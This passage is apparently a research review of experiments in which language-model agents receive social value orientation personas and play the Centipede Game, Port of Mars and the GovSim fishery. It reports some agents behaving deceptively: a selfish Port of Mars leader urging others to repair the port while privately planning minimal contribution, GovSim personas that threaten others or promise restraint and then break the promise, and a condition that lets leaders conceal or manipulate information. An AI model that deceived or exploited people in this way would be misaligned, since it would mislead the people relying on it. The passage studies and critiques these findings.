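The utility rule from the prisoner's dilemma (cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × the other's payoff) can show whether the differences between turns are reasonable. Suppose an agent expects the other player to stop on the next turn. On turn 1, passing would lower its own payoff from 30 to 20 and raise the other player's from 10 to 60, so it should pass if 50 sin θ > 10 cos θ, which means θ above 11.3°. The thresholds for turns 2 to 5 are 23.2°, 29.1°, 32.5° and 34.7°. On turn 6 of the fair-end game, where passing leads to the equal split, the threshold is 26.6°.

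If this rule described the models, stopping would become more common from turn 1 to turn 5, and the rate on turn 6 of the fair-end game would fall between those for turns 2 and 3. At 37°, the fitted rates follow this order exactly in both games. At 8°, the only exception is turn 4, which has a lower rate than turn 3. This may be due to GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, whose default stopping probability also dropped on turn 4. So the models' choices seem to depend at least partly on the payoffs.

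A's choice also depends on what A expects B to do. If A expects B to choose the equal split at the end of the fair-end game, A's threshold on turn 5 falls from 34.7° to 6.3°, so even an individualist at 8° should pass. This may help explain why the people who passed at least once included many more individualists in the fair-end game than in the zero-end game. Saponara and colleagues didn't ask the models what they expected the other player to do, so the effect of a profile on an agent's expectations is unknown.

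### Graded behaviour or a response to the label

The smooth curves aren't evidence of a graded response, because a logistic fit to pooled data would look much the same even if each model switched abruptly. An appendix shows a separate curve for each model on each turn, but these curves are also logistic, and each still combines the participant and predictor prompts.

Another difficulty is that the three most common angles in the human profiles can't distinguish a graded response from an all-or-none one. These angles were 8°, 35° and 37°, with 9%, 15% and 14% of the sample. For an agent that expects the other player to stop next, 8° is below all the thresholds calculated above, while 35° and 37° are above them all. Such an agent would stop on every turn at 8° and pass on every turn at 35° or 37°, except on the last turn of the zero-end game. The remaining 62% of the sample included intermediate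 angles, but none of the angles in this group had more than 5% of the sample.

A better check would be to plot the 56 stopping probabilities separately for each model, turn and prompt version. Saponara and colleagues have made their data available, so this shouldn't require new experiments. Each point would be a probability rather than a single choice, and a model with a graded response would have intermediate values at intermediate angles. If a model relied on the category names, its probabilities would form two flat groups, one on each side of the 22.45° boundary.

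Such a plot still couldn't show which part of the prompt mattered, because the record of choices, the angle and the category name always appeared together. Separating their effects requires an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of the prompt to find out what each contributes. Researchers could run every profile with each part alone and with each pair of parts. They could also combine a selfish person's record with the label "prosocial" and see which one the model follows.

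Two profiles whose angles both round to 37° would make an especially useful test. Someone who always chooses the most equal allocation scores 37.48°, while someone who always maximises the joint total, and prefers the larger share when totals are equal, scores 37.09°. Both people are prosocial, so only their records of choices differ.

The two profiles call for different play in the zero-end game, though, because the gap between the players' payoffs grows from 20 points on turn 1 to 120 on turn 6. A person who wants points but dislikes inequality has good reason to stop early, while a person who wants the largest total should keep passing until turn 6. If a model plays both profiles exactly the same way, it is probably relying on the angle or the label.

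A longer persona description doesn't necessarily make a model more human-like. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) compared agents with no persona, 6 traits or 21 traits as proposers and responders in a bargaining game. The traits brought some models closer to human data, but the improvements for proposers were limited and varied between models.

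The profiles may also have less influence in a game with more narrative. The Centipede Game prompt contains only rules and payoffs, and calls the two actions X and Y. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), the narrative around a task explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in agents' information-gathering as their personas did, although personas still had strong effects within a given narrative.

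### Measuring the models' own preferences

Saponara and colleagues also gave the Slider Measure to the models without a profile, to see whether the models' own SVO explained their default play. They found no relation on average, and the measured SVO depended on how they asked the questions.

Most models had a higher SVO when predicting a participant's choices than when choosing for themselves. The difference was usually small, but with the options in their standard order, GPT-5.4 was self-interested when choosing for itself and prosocial when predicting. Reversing the order of each item's nine options, which doesn't change their payoffs, lowered the average SVO. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano became less prosocial, while GPT-5.4 became more prosocial.

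A preference for options near the top of a list could produce the average shift. An agent that always picks the first option scores about 30° (prosocial) with the standard order and about 15° (individualist) with the reversed order. An agent that answers at random scores about 23°, very near the boundary between the two categories.

All the models' average scores fell between 8° and 37°, the range between the most common human scores. Agents that pick the first option or answer at random also fall within that range, so these averages alone don't show human-like preferences. Saponara and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens for each answer, so at least four of the nine options had no recorded probability.

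People's scores are much more stable. When people took the Slider Measure twice, a week apart, their scores correlated at 0.915. Models' questionnaire answers seem especially sensitive to wording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave models five versions of each prompt and found that scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3%, compared with 2.5% for decisions in described situations.

Saponara and colleagues conclude that conditioning doesn't require a model to have stable social preferences of its own, only to predict how a person with a given profile would act. This is a reasonable reading, since the profiles changed the models' play even though the measured SVO was unreliable. It also means that an experimenter shouldn't treat a model's measured angle as the starting point for making it more or less selfish. A model that scores 20° by default may play quite differently when a prompt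 assigns it an angle of 20°, so the experimenter has to measure its default behaviour in the game itself.

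## Social value angles in the Port of Mars game

Slumbers and colleagues had groups of five agents play Port of Mars, which is much more complicated than the Centipede Game. They gave each agent an SVO angle with an explanation of the scale, whereas the profiles in the Centipede Game included a record of choices. All the agents ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because Google offered free access to it. Google has since released several generations of models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

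In *A Generative Port of Mars*, an early version of the work, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen explain that they wanted to use agents because group experiments on this kind of problem need many people from varied backgrounds, who are hard to recruit.

### The game

In Port of Mars, five players are settlers who share a habitat. Each has ten "time blocks" to spend per round, and every block spent on the shared infrastructure raises its health by one. Health starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round through wear and tear. If it reaches zero, the port collapses and everyone loses. The game lasts nine rounds, but the players don't know this in advance. If the port survives to the end, the player with the most points wins.

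Players use their remaining blocks to buy resources, which they exchange for goals worth points. A player can buy one resource for a few blocks and two others for more, but has to trade for the last two. Each round also brings one random event, such as a dust storm, or two if the port's health is below 65 and three if it is below 35, so a neglected port becomes more vulnerable.

Some goals require no resources but damage the port. Slumbers and colleagues call these "dirty cards". One example in their prompts earns the player 6 points and lowers the port's health by 12 points. Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024), who ran the game online with students, report in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* that human players called such cards "screw cards".

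Wear and tear removes 225 points of health over nine rounds, so a group has to restore at least 126 to survive, even if nothing else goes wrong. That takes an average of 2.8 blocks per player per round, while keeping health constant takes 5. Even a purely selfish player has a reason to put some blocks into infrastructure, since nobody wins if the port collapses, but would prefer the others to contribute.

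Each round starts with a meeting. A single call to the model, with all five angles in the prompt, produces everything the agents say. Another call summarises the conversation for each agent. Each agent then makes its own decisions in separate calls.

### Adjectives and worldviews

Slumbers and colleagues first checked whether agents responded to obvious personas. Agents prompted with selfish adjectives put an average of 8.3 blocks per game into infrastructure, compared with 40.8 for agents prompted with cooperative ones. The selfish agents also used dirty cards more often when they had the chance (25% of the time versus 11%) and scored more points (8.8 versus 3.7).

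A second check used four cultural worldviews, each described in two or three short statements. Janssen, Gharavi and Yichao (2020) had used a questionnaire to sort human players of the original card game into the same four groups.

| Worldview | Dirty cards used, agents | Dirty cards used, people | Infrastructure blocks, agents | Infrastructure blocks, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 15% | 14.3% | 13 | 51 |
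| Egalitarian individualist | 13% | 14% | 17 | 53 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 7% | 11.5% | 34 | 52 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 4% | 8% | 32 | 48 |

The worldview groups ranked in the same order by use of dirty cards among agents as among people, and Slumbers and colleagues count this as evidence that the simulation is realistic. But the prompt for egalitarian communitarians tells them to avoid decisions that "negatively impact anyone", which comes close to forbidding dirty cards. Infrastructure spending didn't differ significantly between the human groups, but communitarian agents spent about twice as much as individualist ones.

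### Five angles in one group

In the main experiment, every group had one agent at each of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°, with the roles shuffled between games. The averages at the two ends of the scale were far apart:

| | −15° agent | 60° agent |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 10 | 4 |
| Infrastructure blocks per round | 3 | 7 |
| Dirty cards used when available | 60% | 20% |

Points generally fell as the angle rose, because more prosocial agents spent more on infrastructure and had less left for their own goals. Over a whole game, the −15° agent rarely spent more than 40 blocks on infrastructure, while the 60° agent rarely spent less than that. Agents used dirty cards least at the highest angle, but Slumbers and colleagues found no clear linear decrease across the five angles. Agents with low angles also rejected more trades and were far more likely to ask for more than they offered.

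The models that Saponara and colleagues tested probably also responded more strongly to SVO than people do. In the online study by Janssen and colleagues, students spent 0.017 more blocks per round for each additional degree of SVO, after adjusting for the state of the port and other factors. That comes to 1.3 blocks over the 75 degrees from −15° to 60°, about a third of the 4-block difference between the agents. The comparison is rough because few of the students had angles near either end of that range.

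The adjectives and the angles don't fit on a single scale of selfishness. The −15° agent seems less selfish than the agents with selfish adjectives if judged by infrastructure, on which it spent a total of about 27 blocks over nine rounds, three times as much as they did. But it also used dirty cards more than twice as often, which was more selfish. Some of this may come from differences between the groups they played in.

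### Why spending followed the angle more closely

This is partly because an agent can spend from 0 to 10 blocks on infrastructure, but either plays a dirty card or doesn't. It also decides on infrastructure every round, while a dirty card is only sometimes available, so its dirty-card rate is based on fewer decisions.

An agent with constant weights on its own and others' payoffs also has a reason to spend a moderate amount here, unlike in the dictator game. The first few blocks may prevent a collapse, while later ones only add to a safe margin. The agent can stop once it values the added safety less than what it gives up by spending another block, and a more prosocial agent will stop later.

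The prompt also included an example of moderate spending, in which an agent spends 4 blocks while "balancing my personal goals with team success". In other sample answers, agents spend 1, 2 and 8 blocks. All agents saw the same samples, whatever their angle. An agent at a middle angle could copy the balanced answer, and the averages of 3 and 7 fall within the range of the samples.

Dirty cards are also a less reliable sign of selfishness. Slumbers and colleagues point out that a player can make up for the damage by spending more on infrastructure, which can be reasonable given the numbers in their prompts. In one sample answer, an ordinary goal takes 7 blocks and earns 4 points, or 1.75 blocks per point, while a dirty card earns 6 points and does 12 points of damage. A player who repairs all of the damage spends 2 blocks per point, slightly more than for the ordinary goal. An altruistic agent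 could therefore use the card and then repair the port. Janssen and colleagues found that students who used such cards did spend more on infrastructure, though not enough to undo the damage.

A better measure would subtract the damage an agent causes from the health it restores. If this net contribution rose steadily with the angle, the irregular use of dirty cards would matter much less.

### The number, the category or the rank

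All the agents ran on the same model, so the results can't be an average over models that switch at different angles. They are still averages over games, roles and states of the port, so an agent could alternate between low and high spending without this showing in the results.

It is also unclear whether the agents used the number itself. The prompt describes the angle as the value placed on one's own outcomes "relative to the outcomes of others". Taken literally, this wrongly suggests that a higher angle means more selfishness. The agents probably got the direction from the list of categories that followed, which labels high angles altruistic and low ones competitive.

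The agents' published reasoning supports this. One agent notes that −15° makes it "Competitive" and spends 2 blocks, while another calls itself "a Prosocial player" and spends 5. Both misread the rules and failed to recognise that the port's health was about to fall to 22, which is low enough for three events. The competitive agent also took its label to mean putting its own gains first, rather than wanting the others to do badly.

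The five angles fall into four categories, and only 0° and 15° share one. An agent that ignored the angle and responded only to the category could therefore produce four levels of behavior, which would look like a gradual change on a chart with five points. Testing several angles within one category, such as 25°, 35°, 45° and 55°, would show whether the angle itself has an effect.

Another possible explanation is that agents acted according to their place in the group. Every group contained the same five angles, so the −15° agent was always the most selfish member and the 60° agent always the most generous. Each agent's decision prompt states only its own angle, but the calls that generate the meeting and its summary include all five, so an agent could learn its place that way.

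The next table shows three rules that all match the observed averages at the two ends. (The values in between are calculated for illustration.)

| Angle | Spending rises evenly with the angle | Spending rises evenly with the category | Spending rises evenly with the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0° | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 15° | 4.6 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 30° | 5.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 60° | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

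At any angle, the three rules differ by at most 0.7 blocks, so it would take very precise averages to tell them apart.

Even if an agent doesn't know its rank, the other agents' spending affects its choices by changing the state of the port. If the 60° agent spends 7 blocks per round, the port stays healthier and the −15° agent can safely spend less. Five agents at −15° might each spend more than 3 blocks because nobody else is maintaining the port, or they might all spend less and lose it. To measure the effect of the angle alone, an experimenter could group one agent at a time with four scripted partners, as Sakai and colleagues did with a single scripted partner in the prisoner's dilemma.

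Slumbers and colleagues ran a second set of groups, with angles of −30°, −15°, 0°, 15° and 60°. These groups did worse on all three measures, spending less on infrastructure, often scoring fewer points per player, and distributing the points less equally. Slumbers and colleagues attribute the low scores to frequent collapses, which leave everyone with nothing.

The second set could also help separate the effect of an agent's angle from that of its rank within the group, because the −15° agent is no longer the most selfish member. If it still spends 3 blocks, its angle probably matters more than its rank. If it spends more, it may be responding to its rank or to the worse condition of the port. This test requires comparing the spending of individual agents, but Slumbers and colleagues compare only the results of whole groups.

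### Survival and communication

In the main experiment, 81% of the agents' groups survived. This is surprisingly high, because only 15 of the 41 student groups (37%) survived in the online study, and the students should have had an advantage because they were more prosocial. Of the 165 students whose results Janssen and colleagues analysed, 82% scored as prosocial, and their average angle was about 30°, compared with 18° in the agents' groups.

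Slumbers and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have a prosocial tendency that the SVO prompt can't fully override, or the agents may have survived more often because they held a meeting every round. Student groups that survived also communicated about 10% more than those that didn't.

Meetings can't explain most of the gap between the agents' and the students' survival rates. When Slumbers and colleagues removed meetings, 71% of the agents' groups still survived, almost twice the students' rate. The drop from 81% with meetings to 71% without them is uncertain, since a difference of that size would need about 140 games in each condition to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

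Without meetings, agents spent less on infrastructure at every angle, and the change was significant at −15°, 0° and 60°. For the most selfish agent, removing the meetings had no significant effect on dirty cards. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that this is because the players mostly discussed infrastructure and trades. The model wrote the whole conversation in one call, so the meeting may have worked more like a joint plan for all five players than an exchange between them.

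The model plausibly has a prosocial tendency, because even the −15° agent spent slightly more than 2.8 blocks per round, the minimum a group needs from each player. But a selfish agent trying to avoid a collapse might do the same. Testing groups of agents with no persona would show how much the model spends by default.

Janssen, Gharavi and Yichao found that most groups playing the original card game kept the port from collapsing, so the students' low survival rate isn't a fixed standard for human groups either.

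### Selfish and altruistic leaders

Slumbers and colleagues also appointed leaders, whereas agents elect them in some other experiments. In one version everyone knew who the leader was, in another only the leader knew, and in a third everyone except the leader knew. In all three, groups survived less often as the leader's angle rose, and they did worst with leaders at 30° and 60°.

One explanation from Slumbers and colleagues is that selfish leaders persuade others to maintain the port while saving their own blocks. In one meeting, a −15° leader said "We can worry about our personal goals later" but privately planned to "contribute minimally to the port's health". Altruistic leaders already spend so much that leadership can hardly make them spend more.

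The leader's words came from a call that generated lines for all five players, while its plan came from a separate call for the leader alone. The contrast between them looks like deception, but the model may just have written a typical leader's speech in one call and a typical selfish decision in the other. A fairer test of whether an agent misleads the others would have each agent write its own messages with its private plan already in the prompt.

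Persuasion is also a weaker explanation for the version in which leaders didn't know their role, because those leaders had no reason to act differently. The other players may have relaxed when they knew an altruist was in charge, or they may have followed a competitive leader's demands more readily.

Slumbers and colleagues conclude that a recognised leader helps a group survive. The published totals imply that about 83% of groups survived when everyone knew who the leader was, compared with about 67% in each of the two versions where only some players knew. But 81% of the groups in the main experiment survived without a leader. Announcing a leader to everyone therefore made almost no difference, and telling only some players seems to have made survival less likely.

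## Greedy agents and prosocial leaders in a shared-resource simulation

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) in *Cooperate or Collapse* to test whether groups of language-model agents can manage a renewable resource. A single agent in GovSim can ask for the entire shared stock in the first month. In Port of Mars, a selfish agent can do less damage by holding back because each player has only ten time blocks per round. Other researchers have since used GovSim to test greedy agents and leaders with assigned social values.

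### The rules

Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program carries out all five choices at once. If the agents together ask for more than the lake contains, the program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time. A mayor then announces what each agent caught, and the agents talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a group survives if the lake lasts twelve months.

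Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to shepherds who bring flocks to a shared pasture and factory owners who pollute a river as they produce goods. All agents receive a prompt to maximise their long-run income, so the default agents already have a selfish goal, but that goal gives them a reason to leave enough fish for next month.

### One ton too many

A full lake can lose 50 tons a month and recover completely, which allows each of the five agents 10 tons. The table shows what happens if all five take the same amount every month. (These are calculations from the rules, not results from the simulation.)

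| Monthly catch per agent | Stock at the start of each month | Each agent's total after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 throughout | 108 |
| 10 | 100 throughout | 120 |
| 11 | 100, 90, 70, 30, then nothing | 39 |
| 12 | 100, 80, 40, then nothing | 32 |
| 20 | 100, then nothing | 20 |

Raising each agent's catch from 9 to 10 tons gives it 12 tons more over the year. Raising the catch by one more ton, to 11, makes the group collapse. The fourth harvest empties the lake, and each agent ends the year with 81 tons less than it would have at 10.

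A single agent can cause the collapse. If four agents each take 10 tons a month and the fifth takes 11, the stock falls to 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 tons, and the sixth harvest empties it. The shortfall more than doubles every month, so the group has to cut its catch early to stop the decline.

How much a greedy agent can take without reducing the stock also depends on how much the others take. If the other four take 9 tons each, the fifth can take 14, and if they take 6 each, it can take 26. A greedy persona that could ruin a lake already fished to its limit might therefore do no harm in a more cautious group.

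### Survival without assigned personas

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario at a temperature of zero. Only five models ever survived all twelve months:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen 110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
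| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the figures are now useful mainly as a baseline for later experiments. The story given to the agents can also strongly affect the outcome. Groups of GPT-4-turbo agents survived every time as fishermen and never as shepherds, although the numbers in the two games are identical.

Many groups probably collapsed because they misjudged how much they could sustainably take, so a collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were selfish. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' memory that gave the sustainable catch and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more. The sentence didn't tell the agents what to value, but it lengthened survival by an average of four months. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B went from surviving none of their five runs to surviving all of them. When models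 chose a harvest on their own, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time.

Recording only whether groups survive can also miss large changes in behaviour. Piatti and colleagues measured overuse as the percentage of individual harvests that exceeded the sustainable level. When they stopped GPT-4o agents from talking to each other, overuse in the fishery rose from 0.35% to 32%, yet every group still survived.

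Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setup. They confirmed that large models could sustain the fish stock with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. Among the newer models they added, DeepSeek-V3 was one of the best performers and GPT-4o-mini did poorly. They also mixed these two models in groups of five, with either four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent or two and three respectively, and found that a stronger model could lead a weaker one to behave more sustainably.

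An agent that overfishes by mistake may accept correction more readily than one with a greedy persona. Curvo and colleagues did not repeat the original experiment with a greedy agent, and they left out the pasture and the river, where the original groups failed most often.

### The greedy newcomer

In that experiment, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months and then added a fifth. The new agent's persona included the words "you just want to make money" and made it indifferent to whether any fish remained and willing to break the rules. It had no memory of the first three months.

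Over the three scenarios, the survival rate fell from 53% (eight of 15 runs) to 33% (five of 15). The average survival time fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months, and overuse rose from 10.8% to 15.7%. Harvests also became less equal, falling from 94 to 72 on a scale where 100 means that all agents harvest the same total.

The averages combine very different results:

| Scenario | Survival without newcomer | Survival with newcomer | Months survived without newcomer | Months survived with newcomer |
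|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 100% | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Pasture | 20% | 0% | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Pollution | 40% | 0% | 9.2 | 3.4 |

The fishery probably survived because GPT-4o agents fished so cautiously. In the original runs, they caught an average of 71 tons each over the year, or about 6 per month, when they could have caught 10. With four such agents, a fifth could take about 26 tons a month. The average catch rose from 71 tons to 81 when the greedier newcomer joined, because it caught fish that the others would have left. The paper seems to show a fall from 109 tons, but that figure is for GPT-4-turbo.

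In the pollution scenario, the newcomer can't have caused every collapse. It first harvested in month 4, but the published average and spread of the survival times imply that at least two of the five groups had collapsed by the end of month 3. In the pasture scenario, all five groups lasted until the newcomer arrived and then collapsed in its first or second month.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the four original agents also received a new persona, which describes each of them as a local who cares about "your village and its people". If this persona made them more restrained than the default agents, the experiment underestimates the damage a greedy newcomer would do to an ordinary group.

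In one fishery run, the newcomer took a large catch in month 4 and then reduced it after talking with the others. Piatti and colleagues interpret this as the group teaching the newcomer its norm. The change could also be selfish, since an agent that wants money earns more if the fish population survives. An experimenter could test between these explanations by letting the newcomer see the state of the lake but not the conversation.

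The persona makes the agent both selfish and impatient. A selfish but patient agent would protect the stock for its own future income, while an altruistic but impatient one might empty it to feed the village today. Because the prompt raises selfishness and lowers concern for the future at the same time, we can't tell which change caused the collapse. This problem doesn't arise in a single round of the Ultimatum Game, because the agent has no future rounds to consider.

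### Six kinds of uncooperative agent

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, used GovSim to compare six types of uncooperative behaviour, with one uncooperative agent in each group. They report the effects of each type in the fishery with GPT-4.1-mini as a chart, from which they describe this order:

| Type | What the agent does | How soon the resource collapses |
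|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Takes a lot early, so that others must accept less | Among the fastest |
| Greedy exploitation | Takes as much as possible throughout | Among the fastest |
| Threat | Demands a large share and threatens to take everything | In between |
| Panic buying | Takes more for fear that others will do so first | In between |
| Strategic deception | Promises restraint and breaks the promise | Slower |
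| Punishment | Holds back until someone breaks a limit, then takes a lot | Slowest |

The order ranks the types by the damage each caused, not by how selfish they are. A panicking agent expects others to defect, while a greedy one takes as much as it can whatever they do. A punishing agent may cooperate for the whole game if nobody breaks the limit, so its rank depends largely on how the others behave. Choosing panic buying from the middle of the list therefore wouldn't give an experimenter a moderately greedy agent.

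For each model they tested, Kulshreshtha and colleagues compare fully cooperative groups with the average over all six types:

| Model | Rounds survived, cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative agent | Overuse, cooperative | Overuse, one uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
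| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

Cooperative agents survived all twelve rounds with no overuse only when they ran on the two GPT models, although the abstract states that they always did. Mistral 7B agents emptied the resource in the first round even without an uncooperative agent, so adding one could not shorten their survival.

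The text describes groups of four agents, but the results fit groups of five. When Mistral 7B agents emptied the stock of 100 units in the first round, they received an average of 20 units, a fifth of the total. Cooperative GPT agents earned 120 units each over twelve rounds, which is the sustainable maximum for a group of five.

If one agent in five overharvests every time and the others never do, overuse is 20%. Most of the figures in the last column are well above that, so the supposedly cooperative agents must also have overharvested. They may have done so without becoming greedier. If the stock falls from 100 to 70, the sustainable share falls from 10 units to 7, so an agent that still takes 10 now counts as overusing the resource.

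### When the prompt prescribes the harvest

The greedy persona instructs the agent to "Be Openly Selfish", always choose the highest amount possible, ignore sustainability and refuse to compromise. It also sets a target of more than 200 units and instructs the agent to deplete the area as quickly as possible. Under the definition of greedy exploitation, however, such an agent often hides its greed behind polite language, so the prompt tests only open greed.

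The prompt then gives a harvest and a message for every round. In the sample plan, the agent takes 25 units in each of the first five rounds, 18 in the sixth and 2 in the seventh. A model that takes 25 units has followed a given number and may not have inferred anything from the word "selfish". Such a prompt is useful for testing how much damage a group can withstand, but it hardly tests whether a model acts on stated values.

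Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose these numbers, not the agent's own model. It wrote five candidate plans, rejected invalid ones, scored the rest and revised the winner after each round. The score depended partly on the uncooperative agent's expected payoff. Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured the contribution of these steps with an index of "system health", on which a perfectly stable group scores 100. Groups scored 51.1 when plans weren't checked or scored and 16.1 under the full procedure. The stated type of behaviour was the same in both cases, so the planning procedure accounts for much of the damage.

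The plan isn't very profitable unless the other agents reduce their harvests. If the other four keep taking 10 units each, the stock falls from 100 to 70 and then to 10, and the greedy agent collects about 52 units in all, less than half of the 120 it could have collected by taking 10 every round. If the others cut their harvests to 6 each, it can take 25 in each of the twelve rounds, for a total of 300.

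Threatening agents did less damage than greedy ones. Both personas demand 25 units every month, but the threatening agent also warns that it will take everything if opposed. The other agents may have believed the warning and cut their own harvests, which would make the stock last longer even though the threatening agent took just as much. The published results don't show whether this happened.

To test intensity, an experimenter would need to hold the agent's type constant and remove the prescribed harvests. For example, the prompts could describe an agent as slightly, moderately or extremely greedy, give each version the same information about the stock, and let the model choose the amount. Prescribing harvests of 12, 18 and 25 units in three prompts would also produce a graded response, but the gradation would come from the experimenter's numbers. A control with an altruistic persona and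 an instruction to take 25 units would show how far the number alone determines the harvest.

### Leaders with different social values

The personas in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) don't specify how much to harvest. The paper's version of the fishery has eight agents and lasts six months. Each month, the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. With the average factor of 2, each agent can sustainably take 6.25 tons from a full lake.

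Ordinary agents have no assigned values. Leaders receive a social value orientation (SVO) angle, the matching category and a description of all four categories. Each month they write a policy for the group, see everyone's harvest and report on it. In some groups one agent leads throughout, while in others neutral agents vote each month for one of four candidates.

The groups with a permanent leader provide the clearest comparison of the categories. The table covers the condition in which the prompt asked agents to be honest, with ten runs for each combination of model and leader:

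| Leader | Survival, GPT-4o | Survival, GPT-4.1 | Survival, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Leader's monthly catch, GPT-4o | Leader's monthly catch, GPT-4.1 | Leader's monthly catch, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 80% | 90% | 100% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Prosocial | 90% | 100% | 100% | 4.9 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Individualistic | 40% | 40% | 90% | 9.1 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| Competitive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.7 | 49.0 | 64.5 |
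| No leader | 0% | 30% | 90% | – | – | – |

In all three models, leaders took more as their category became more selfish. In the two GPT models, individualistic leaders took roughly twice as much as prosocial ones, and competitive leaders took four or five times as much as individualistic ones. In Gemini, catches in the three least selfish categories differed by only about a ton, but competitive leaders took twelve times as much as individualistic ones. Gemini's pattern is close to all-or-none, but four categories are too few to show whether the change is abrupt.

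Faulkner and colleagues drew a new angle within the category for each leader, so their runs could be used to test whether leaders followed the exact angle or only the category. The Port of Mars experiment left this question open. The published averages can't answer it because they combine all angles within a category.

Prosocial leaders did not always produce the largest total harvest for the group, which is how Faulkner and colleagues define social welfare. With GPT-4o, the total was 221 tons under prosocial leaders, 182 under altruistic ones, 165 under individualistic ones and 101 under competitive ones. With GPT-4.1, it was slightly higher under altruistic leaders (178 tons) than under prosocial ones (173).

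Extreme restraint can be as unproductive as greed, which survival rates alone don't show. When the prompt allowed GPT-4.1 agents to conceal or manipulate information, groups with altruistic leaders always survived but caught only 103 tons in six months. Groups with competitive leaders caught 100 tons, emptying the lake in the first month.

Permission to deceive also changed how leaders with the same persona behaved, even though Faulkner and colleagues described the four categories identically in both conditions. Under the honest prompt, Gemini's individualistic leaders looked almost prosocial, taking 5.4 tons per month. They took 15.3 tons under the deceptive prompt, and their groups' survival rate fell from 90% to 20%.

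### Followers and elections

Overfishing by the other agents sometimes contributed to the collapse under a competitive leader. GPT-4o's competitive leaders took about 35 tons in the first month, so the seven other agents took about 65 between them, or about 9 each, which is well above the sustainable amount. GPT-4o groups without a leader never survived either. With Gemini, the leader took about 65 tons and the others about 5 each, so its neutral agents may have fished responsibly while the leader took the rest.

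The effect of a leader depends on how the group behaves without one. With GPT-4o, leaderless groups had a 0% survival rate, so a competitive leader could not lower it, but a prosocial leader raised it to 90%. With Gemini, leaderless groups already survived 90% of the time, so a prosocial leader helped mainly by getting them to fish more, which raised the total harvest from 114 tons to 224.

These results are the opposite of those in the Port of Mars experiment, where groups survived less often as the leader's angle rose. One reason may be that a selfish leader in Port of Mars could do little direct harm, whereas a leader in GovSim can set a damaging policy and remove most of the stock before anyone can respond.

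Neutral agents strongly preferred prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. The choice was rarely difficult. Although the prompt told leaders to keep their SVO secret, one competitive candidate's published agenda promises "Self-Interest First" and a significant part of the quota for itself. The votes show that the models could recognise an openly selfish policy, but not whether they could detect a selfish candidate who campaigned as an altruist.

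Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership increased welfare by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with no leader. Weighting the eight conditions in their tables equally gives smaller increases of about 43% and 58%. The groups also differed in their agents' personas. All agents in the leaderless groups were neutral, but in an eight-agent group with four candidates, half of the agents had an SVO persona, including the three candidates who lost each vote.

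Elections limited the damage from competitive agents. In groups with one candidate from each category, GPT-4o's competitive candidate took an average of 11.5 tons per month, compared with 34.7 as a permanent leader. The figures were 13.3 and 49.0 for GPT-4.1, and 9.1 and 64.5 for Gemini. Some of the difference arises because permanent competitive leaders usually harvested only once, from a full lake, but competitive agents' harvests still varied greatly with their position in the group.

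Group size also changed the effect of a persona. In honest groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents, where the sustainable catch is only 2.5 tons each, permanent prosocial leaders caught 1.5 tons, down from 3.9 in groups of eight, and all their groups survived. Individualistic leaders caught 15.8 tons, up from 9.2, and their groups' survival rate fell from 40% to 10%, although the prompt assigned them the same category at both sizes.

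## Prompted values in simulated communities

Agents in the fishing groups could harm each other only by overfishing. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe CIVA, a simulated town whose residents can also kill each other. They modelled it partly on *Artificial Leviathan*, a 2024 simulation in which Dai, Zhang and colleagues used Hobbes's social contract theory to study how a society of agents evolves.

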